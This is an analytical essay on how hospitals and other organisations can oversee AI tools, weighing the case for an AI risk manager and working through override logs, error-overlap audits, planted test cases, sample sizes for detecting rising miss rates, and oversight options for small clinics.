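The best argument for an AI risk manager is that system-level oversight takes time, data and a view across departments, which few professional users have. Someone also has to raise the risks while managers are still deciding whether to buy a tool. Ryan Whelan of the consultancy Accenture says in *Every Company Now Needs An AI Risk Officer* (Alspach, 2026) that discussions of security usually lag behind discussions of business benefits.

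Whelan wants one executive in each organisation to be responsible for AI risk, with the board's support. He admits that this person may face an "uphill battle", because the job is to slow colleagues down. He suggests relying on leaders who already manage risk, such as the general counsel, so his proposal doesn't necessarily require a new full-time post.

Accenture sells advice on this, and the article offers no evidence that companies with a responsible executive have fewer incidents. Other supporters of the role also stand to gain. The IAPP sells training and certificates, and wrote its report with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. Taylor Root, which published *How to make your first AI governance officer hire*, is a recruitment firm. These interests help explain why there is much more advice to create the role than evidence on whether it works, though they do not make the argument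 wrong.

The IAPP reports that organisations with AI governance committees were less likely to complain of an unclear mandate or a lack of understanding on the board. This benefits the people doing the work, but the survey did not measure errors or harm. Well-run organisations may also be more likely to set up a committee in the first place.

### Objections to the role

Many of the people these employers want to hire would know little about the work the AI affects. NYU Langone requires skill in programming and statistics but no clinical training. Its analyst could see that the head CT tool now finds 85% of bleeds instead of 92%, but would need a radiologist to say whether the extra missed bleeds were dangerous.

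An employer can instead choose a clinician. West London NHS Trust has a combined post of *Clinical Safety Officer and AI Lead*, and an advert from St Bernards Hospital, apparently for the same post, asks for a registered nurse, allied health professional or social worker with clinical safety accreditation. Such a person would understand patients better than a data analyst would, but might need help with the statistics and would have to divide her time between the two roles.

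Distance from the work is a separate problem, and even a clinician in a central office would have it. A dashboard can show a tool running normally while nurses on one ward have silenced its alerts because there are too many. The AI risk manager may learn of this only by visiting the ward or talking to the staff.

An AI risk manager's presence could also make users less careful. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Andrews quotes the economist Johannes Walter, who complains that people stop worrying about AI once they hear that a human is overseeing it. He was speaking of human oversight in general, but a radiologist might reason the same way about a tool that the hospital's specialists have approved.

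A small loss of vigilance among radiologists could cancel out an improvement in the AI tool they use. Suppose the tool is wrong on 5% of 1,000 scans and radiologists miss half of those 50 errors, or 25. If they check less carefully because a specialist monitors the tool, and now miss 60%, 30 errors get through. The specialist would have to reduce the tool's error rate to about 4.2% to bring the number back to 25. Nobody seems to have measured whether hiring an AI risk manager has this effect, so the 60% is only an illustration. A hospital could test for it by measuring the share of the tool's errors that radiologists accept before and after it creates the post.

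Cost is the most practical objection for small organisations. At Tampa General's minimum salary, a specialist who covers 50 AI tools costs about $2,800 per tool each year, before benefits and overheads. A clinic with three tools would pay about $47,000 per tool, which could easily exceed the price of the tools. Ten clinics that shared one specialist would pay about $14,000 each, but she would know less about each clinic's patients and staff.

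Some critics doubt that even large organisations need another senior title. Health Tech World's *Chief AI officer* asks whether the NHS needs chief AI officers, and describes a job that includes working with the people already responsible for clinical safety, information governance and cybersecurity. If those people have enough time and the authority to act, a new officer may add little beyond coordination, and coordination will not make up for a lack of either.

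### What changes when AI does the risk analysis

AI can now do much of the routine work in these jobs, such as drafting inventory entries, comparing suppliers' documents with a checklist and searching logs for unusual results. Employers are already planning for this. Mayo Clinic wants to make governance an automated part of how it builds and uses AI, and NYU Langone wants its analyst to automate governance tasks. Golbin (2026), a risk executive, asks in *What happens when AI gets good at your risk management job?* how people can build a valuable career in risk as AI agents take on more of the analysis.

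Automation could improve oversight if employers use the time it saves for monitoring. Suppose AI did three-quarters of the NYU Langone analyst's work on new proposals, freeing 12 hours a week. If she spent those hours on monitoring, her monitoring time would rise from 8 hours a week to 20. But the hospital could instead use them to approve four times as many tools with the same staff, and leave monitoring time unchanged.

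Using AI for part of the work could also make the role affordable for smaller organisations. A clinic that cannot pay a full-time specialist might let an AI system check its tools every night and pay a person for a few hours a month to investigate the warnings. Someone at the clinic would still need the authority to act on them, and would have to answer to patients for any decision to keep using a doubtful tool.

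The AI risk manager would then become a professional user of AI. If an AI system writes a risk assessment and she approves it, she can miss its errors just as a radiologist can miss a wrong reading, and omissions may be the hardest to notice. Her employer could measure how often she misses them by occasionally giving her an assessment with a serious risk removed. Her mistakes could also do more harm than a radiologist's, because approving one faulty assessment can endanger every patient the hospital uses the tool on.

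## How users and risk managers can divide the work

Professional users could oversee individual cases while AI risk managers oversee the system as a whole. Nobody seems to have compared organisations that split the work this way with similar ones that don't. But researchers have tested parts of the arrangement, and simple calculations show what each group can notice.

### Three worked examples

Gaube and colleagues described how oversight could work in several fields, relying on co-authors who know each field well. The table simplifies three of their examples.

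| | Head CT | Hiring | Air traffic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks single outputs | The reporting radiologist | The hiring manager | The controller of each sector of airspace |
| What that person can do | Override a finding or get a second opinion | Ignore the AI's score and assess the applicant independently | Override a recommendation or switch off a faulty function |
| Who looks for patterns | Senior radiologists, safety staff and the system's designers | A technician | Supervisors, engineers and AI developers |
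| Who can stop the system | Senior radiologists and safety staff | The technician or a compliance officer | Controllers, supervisors or compliance officers |
| How a problem moves up | A discrepancy report, then a weekly or monthly review | A report to the technician and the compliance officer | From controller to supervisor, then to engineers and, if necessary, regulators |

In air traffic control, experienced controllers do much of the system-level work themselves. They keep testing the AI and ask colleagues in other sectors what errors they have seen. Safety engineers turn these reports into technical requirements, and developers study which recommendations controllers accepted or rejected. A new version often has to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use it.

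In the hiring example, Gaube and colleagues found a risk that two official overseers would each leave a problem to the other. The AI transcribes recorded interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. Poor sound leads to transcription errors, especially when English is not the applicant's first language, and these errors can lower the score. The hiring manager gets a warning when a transcript looks unreliable, the technician compares scores across groups, and the compliance officer judges whether a reported pattern is unfair.

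Suppose the technician reports that non-native speakers' scores have dropped by ten points. The compliance officer waits for the technician to find the cause, while the technician waits for the officer to decide whether the drop is unfair. Either could stop the tool, but their instructions leave that to their discretion, so it keeps scoring applicants. A fixed rule would prevent this. For example, it could require the technician to stop the tool whenever the gap between native and non-native speakers' scores grows by more than five points, and allow only the compliance officer to restart it.

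*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) demonstrated this danger in experiments where participants monitored an automated system while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Partners who expected the researchers to judge only the team's result checked the system less often and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even together, they did no better than one person. When partners expected feedback on their own performance, each did about as well as someone working alone, and the team did better than one person.

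Hospitals already have a way to keep responsibility clear in a team. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023) points out that every patient admitted to an NHS hospital has a named consultant who is responsible for their care, although many people contribute to the decisions. For each AI tool, an organisation could likewise name one person who is responsible for making sure that someone acts on every report.

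### What pooled records can and cannot show

Suppose a tool used to miss 5% of bleeds in patients over 80, and an update raises this to 10%. To detect the change, someone has to count misses among patients who really had a bleed. The number of such patients needed is roughly:

cases needed = [1.645 × √(p₀ × (1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the old miss rate and p₁ is the new one. The value 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if nothing has changed, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real change. For a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 10%, the formula gives about 150 cases. The tool would miss seven or eight of these bleeds at the old rate and about 15 at the new rate.

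A doctor who sees four such patients a week would need about 37 weeks to collect 150 cases. If 20 doctors pooled their records, they would need less than two weeks. Over 37 weeks, the 20 doctors together would see about 3,000 of these patients, and the tool would miss about 150 more bleeds than before the update. Over two weeks, it would miss about eight more.

These times assume that the hospital quickly learns which patients had a bleed. If that takes a month, the warning comes a month later. Frequent testing also causes false alarms. A risk manager who ran this test every two weeks on ten separate patient groups would run 260 tests a year, and about 13 would raise an alarm even if nothing had changed. She would need either a stricter threshold, which requires more cases, or a quick second check before suspending the tool.

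But the risk manager can't tell from the pooled record which patient the tool misread today. With 80 such patients a week and a miss rate of 10%, she can expect about eight missed bleeds, but she can identify them only after the outcomes are known. A radiologist who reads the scan now might still find the bleed in time to treat it.

When reviewers check only a sample of decisions, they can miss errors in the rest. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) therefore recommends samples that represent different groups, and more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

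### When a second checker adds little

Splitting the work gives each AI tool at least two checkers, and organisations often add an AI system as another. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) argue in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that a second checker helps only to the extent that it fails on different cases from the first. For example, if a doctor and an AI system are wrong on the same 100 of 1,000 cases, using one to check the other catches none of those errors.

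| Cases where both are wrong | Doctor's errors that the AI could reveal |
|---|---|
| 10 (as expected if their errors are independent) | 90 |
| 30 | 70 |
| 100 (they fail on the same cases) | 0 |

Both are 90% accurate in every row, so a hospital that looks only at accuracy could buy a tool that adds nothing.

Some overlap in errors is normal because hard cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. In mammography, cancers that are hard for radiologists also tend to be hard for AI.

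A person may still complement an AI system better than another AI system does. In a comparison on 2,133 written cases, also cited by Amoei and colleagues, physicians' errors differed more from language models' errors than different models' errors differed from each other. But several AI systems together can find more errors than one system alone. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information. Litvak did not count false alarms, which could make the combined list slow to check.

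Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital measure the overlap before it adopts a language model. The audit has four steps:

1. Clinicians record their diagnosis and plan without seeing the AI's answer.
2. Evaluators run a fixed version of the AI on the same information.
3. They score both answers against a standard chosen in advance.
4. They count how often each was wrong alone and how often both were wrong.

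Their example has these results for 1,000 cases:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the AI in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven cases (9.5% × 7.5% = 0.71%). Both are actually wrong in 15, about twice as many.

Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a tool if the overlap between its errors and clinicians' errors is more than 1.2 times the level expected by chance. This seems too strict as a general rule, because the AI in the example could still reveal 80 of the clinicians' 95 errors, compared with 88 if the errors were independent. The number of shared errors and the harm they could do seem more important than the ratio. Amoei and colleagues do recommend a separate, tighter limit for cases that could cause serious harm.

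The test would also be impractical for most hospitals. At the error rates in the example, an audit of 1,000 cases gives such an uncertain estimate that a tool whose errors were independent of the clinicians' would pass only 3% of the time. With 20,000 cases, it would pass 60% of the time. Specialists would have to establish the correct answer for every case and repeat the audit after every major update to the tool.

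A smaller audit could still help a hospital plan its workflow. Amoei and colleagues recommend sending disagreements to a second clinician who has not seen either answer. In the example, this would add at least 140 readings per 1,000 cases. If the second clinician were wrong on 9.5% of them, about 13 errors would remain. Adding the 15 shared errors gives a total of 28 errors, compared with 95 for clinicians working alone. But disputed cases are probably harder than average. If the second clinician were wrong on 30% of them, the total would be 57.

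All these figures assume that clinicians judge each case before they see the AI's answer. If they start to follow the AI, their errors will increasingly match its own, so the hospital would have to repeat the count once the tool is in use. Amoei and colleagues present the framework as conceptual and know of no hospital that has published such an audit of its own cases. A risk manager could organise the audit and do the calculations, but would need clinicians to decide which diagnoses were right.

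### Override logs and escalation

The EDPS recommends recording and analysing all overrides, which are cases where a user rejects an AI output. An override log gives a risk manager early information because she doesn't have to wait for outcomes. But the number of overrides can stay the same while the tool gets much worse.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors by the tool | 50 | 100 |
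| Share that radiologists catch | 60% | 30% |
| Correct overrides in the log | 30 | 30 |
| Errors that nobody catches | 20 | 70 |

In this example, the tool's error rate has doubled and the radiologists have become less careful, so the log looks the same in both months. To detect the change, the hospital must also check outputs that users accepted. The EDPS checklist gives a 10% sample of decision logs as an example. If independent radiologists reread a random 10% of the scans, they would find, on average, about two uncaught errors in January and seven in June.

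The log also needs to show whether the user or the AI was right. *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional cancer centre that uses AI to suggest treatments to a panel of specialists. The centre tracks how often the panel agrees with the AI in different patient groups, and compares the AI's predictions with patients' outcomes after six months. It needs the second measure because a fall in agreement could mean that the AI has got worse, the panel has become too suspicious, or the patients have changed.

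A useful log entry would record the case, the AI's output and software version, the user's decision and reason, and the outcome once it is known. Users are unlikely to write long explanations during a busy shift. Choosing from a short list of reasons, such as "missed finding", "false finding" and "wrong patient data", would take a few seconds, and the answers would be easier to count.

Some problems are too urgent to wait for the next scheduled review. At the fictional cancer centre, a senior physician collects staff reports for a monthly committee meeting, but the clinical lead for AI can immediately switch off the treatment suggestions and leave only the patient data on the screen. The contract requires the supplier to explain the cause of any urgent incident within 48 hours. An employer could add clear rules about what to escalate, so that even a single error that could have killed a patient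 goes to the clinical lead the same day, while a misspelled heading goes into the monthly log.

Junior staff may hesitate to report a problem with a tool that a senior colleague likes. Morgan and colleagues cite research showing that hierarchy in medical teams can stop junior members from sharing opinions and even facts. Reporting directly to the risk manager would help, but only if she has some standing in the organisation herself. A 2022 report that Morgan and colleagues also cite found that the NHS paid digital professionals on administrative and clerical scales, and that few held senior positions or took part in high-level decisions. A risk manager in that position could receive a user's warning quickly but be unable to get anyone to act on it.

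### A minimum working arrangement

A workable split needs at least six parts. The evidence for them varies a great deal.

| Part | What it requires | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Protected time | Users have time to check outputs, and the risk manager has set hours for monitoring | Indirect: research links time pressure to automation bias, but not to a specific amount of time |
| Reporting route | A named person receives reports and has to answer them | Proposed; experiments support individual responsibility |
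| Logged overrides | Staff record rejected outputs and recheck a sample of accepted ones | Proposed |
| Planted test cases | The organisation measures how many known errors users catch | Good for measurement, less certain as a way to improve vigilance |
| Power to suspend | A named person or deputy can stop the tool at once | Proposed; past failures show why it matters |
| Feedback to users | Each user learns how well they did and what happened to their reports | Supported by monitoring experiments, not yet shown in this arrangement |

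Britain's 2020 exam results show what can happen when overseers lack the power to intervene. The regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

Airports have long used planted test cases. Many use threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons or bombs into X-ray images of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that real threats are so rare that screeners become less likely to report them and get almost no feedback. With planted images, screeners learn at once whether they were right. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, airports mainly use the system to train screeners and measure their performance,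 and screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take extra training.

A hospital could insert wrong AI outputs in a similar way, as long as it removed them before they could affect a patient. If each of 20 radiologists received one a month, the hospital would have 240 responses after a year, enough to estimate, to within about six percentage points, how often its radiologists accept wrong outputs. An estimate for a single radiologist would rest on only 12 responses and have an uncertainty of up to 28 points in either direction. She could learn from each mistake, but it would be unfair to rank her against colleagues on so few cases.

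The test should record the user's final decision as well as whether they noticed the error, because a radiologist who doubts an AI finding but leaves it in the report has not protected the patient. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos often recognised an error without changing their own rating. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest, so an employer that plants only large errors will overestimate how well its staff perform.

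This arrangement works poorly if the risk manager never replies to reports. Suppose a radiologist reports three missed bleeds in March and hears nothing. She may reasonably conclude that reporting is a waste of time, and the risk manager then loses one of their best sources of information. A short reply would be enough, such as a message saying that the misses all came from one scanner and that the supplier is correcting the fault.

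### Options for small organisations

A clinic with two doctors can't employ an AI risk manager and would have too few cases to keep one busy. If each doctor sees four relevant patients a week, the clinic needs about 19 weeks to notice that a miss rate has doubled from 5% to 10%. The clinic has three main ways to get help.

The clinic could share a risk manager with others. Ten such clinics together would have enough cases to detect a fault in less than two weeks if it affected all of them. But combining their records can hide a local problem. If the miss rate doubles at only one clinic, perhaps because of a new scanner, the combined rate rises only from 5% to 5.5%. Detecting that would take about 12,000 cases, or almost three years. The shared risk manager therefore has to examine each clinic's results as well as the combined figures, and the clinics have to tell her when they change equipment.

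An outside auditor can bring skills that the clinic lacks and has less reason than the supplier to defend the tool. The EDPS wants audits to cover the people as well as the technology, including whether users follow the system uncritically. It cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. An auditor could then check whether the police were right to follow them. But if the auditor visits once a year, a fault that begins a week after a visit could last almost a year, so someone at the clinic still has to do simple monthly checks.

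The provider could monitor the tool for all its customers. In an example by Gaube and colleagues, patients with diabetes use pumps that adjust their insulin automatically. The patient watches for problems and can switch off the automation, clinicians usually review the records every three months, and the manufacturer's engineers look for faults across many patients. A provider of medical AI could similarly detect a fault that no single clinic would notice for months. But the provider may not learn which diagnoses were wrong unless clinics send it the outcomes, and it has a commercial reason to play down bad results.

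Contracts can reduce this problem. Amoei and colleagues advise buyers to demand evidence of how a tool fails, access to its logs, and the right to test it on their own cases without affecting care. A two-doctor clinic has little power to insist on such terms, but clinics that buy as a group may have enough. Once Article 26 of the EU AI Act applies, a clinic will have its own duties even if the provider monitors the tool.

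Local testing before use is worthwhile, but a small test can miss frequent errors. Dennstädt and colleagues' fictional centre tests its tool on 100 past cases and separately checks the results for patients over 80. If ten of the 100 patients were over 80 and the tool was wrong for 20% of people that age, the centre would still have an 11% chance of seeing no errors among those ten. A clinic could ask the provider or a larger hospital for results on more patients of that age.

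Whichever option it chooses, the clinic needs someone on site who can switch the tool off, and it needs a way to work without the tool. One of the doctors could take this role, with a colleague as deputy. She would need time to read the warnings from the shared risk manager, auditor or provider, but she wouldn't need to calculate miss rates. If nobody has that time, the clinic should not use the tool for decisions that could seriously harm a patient.
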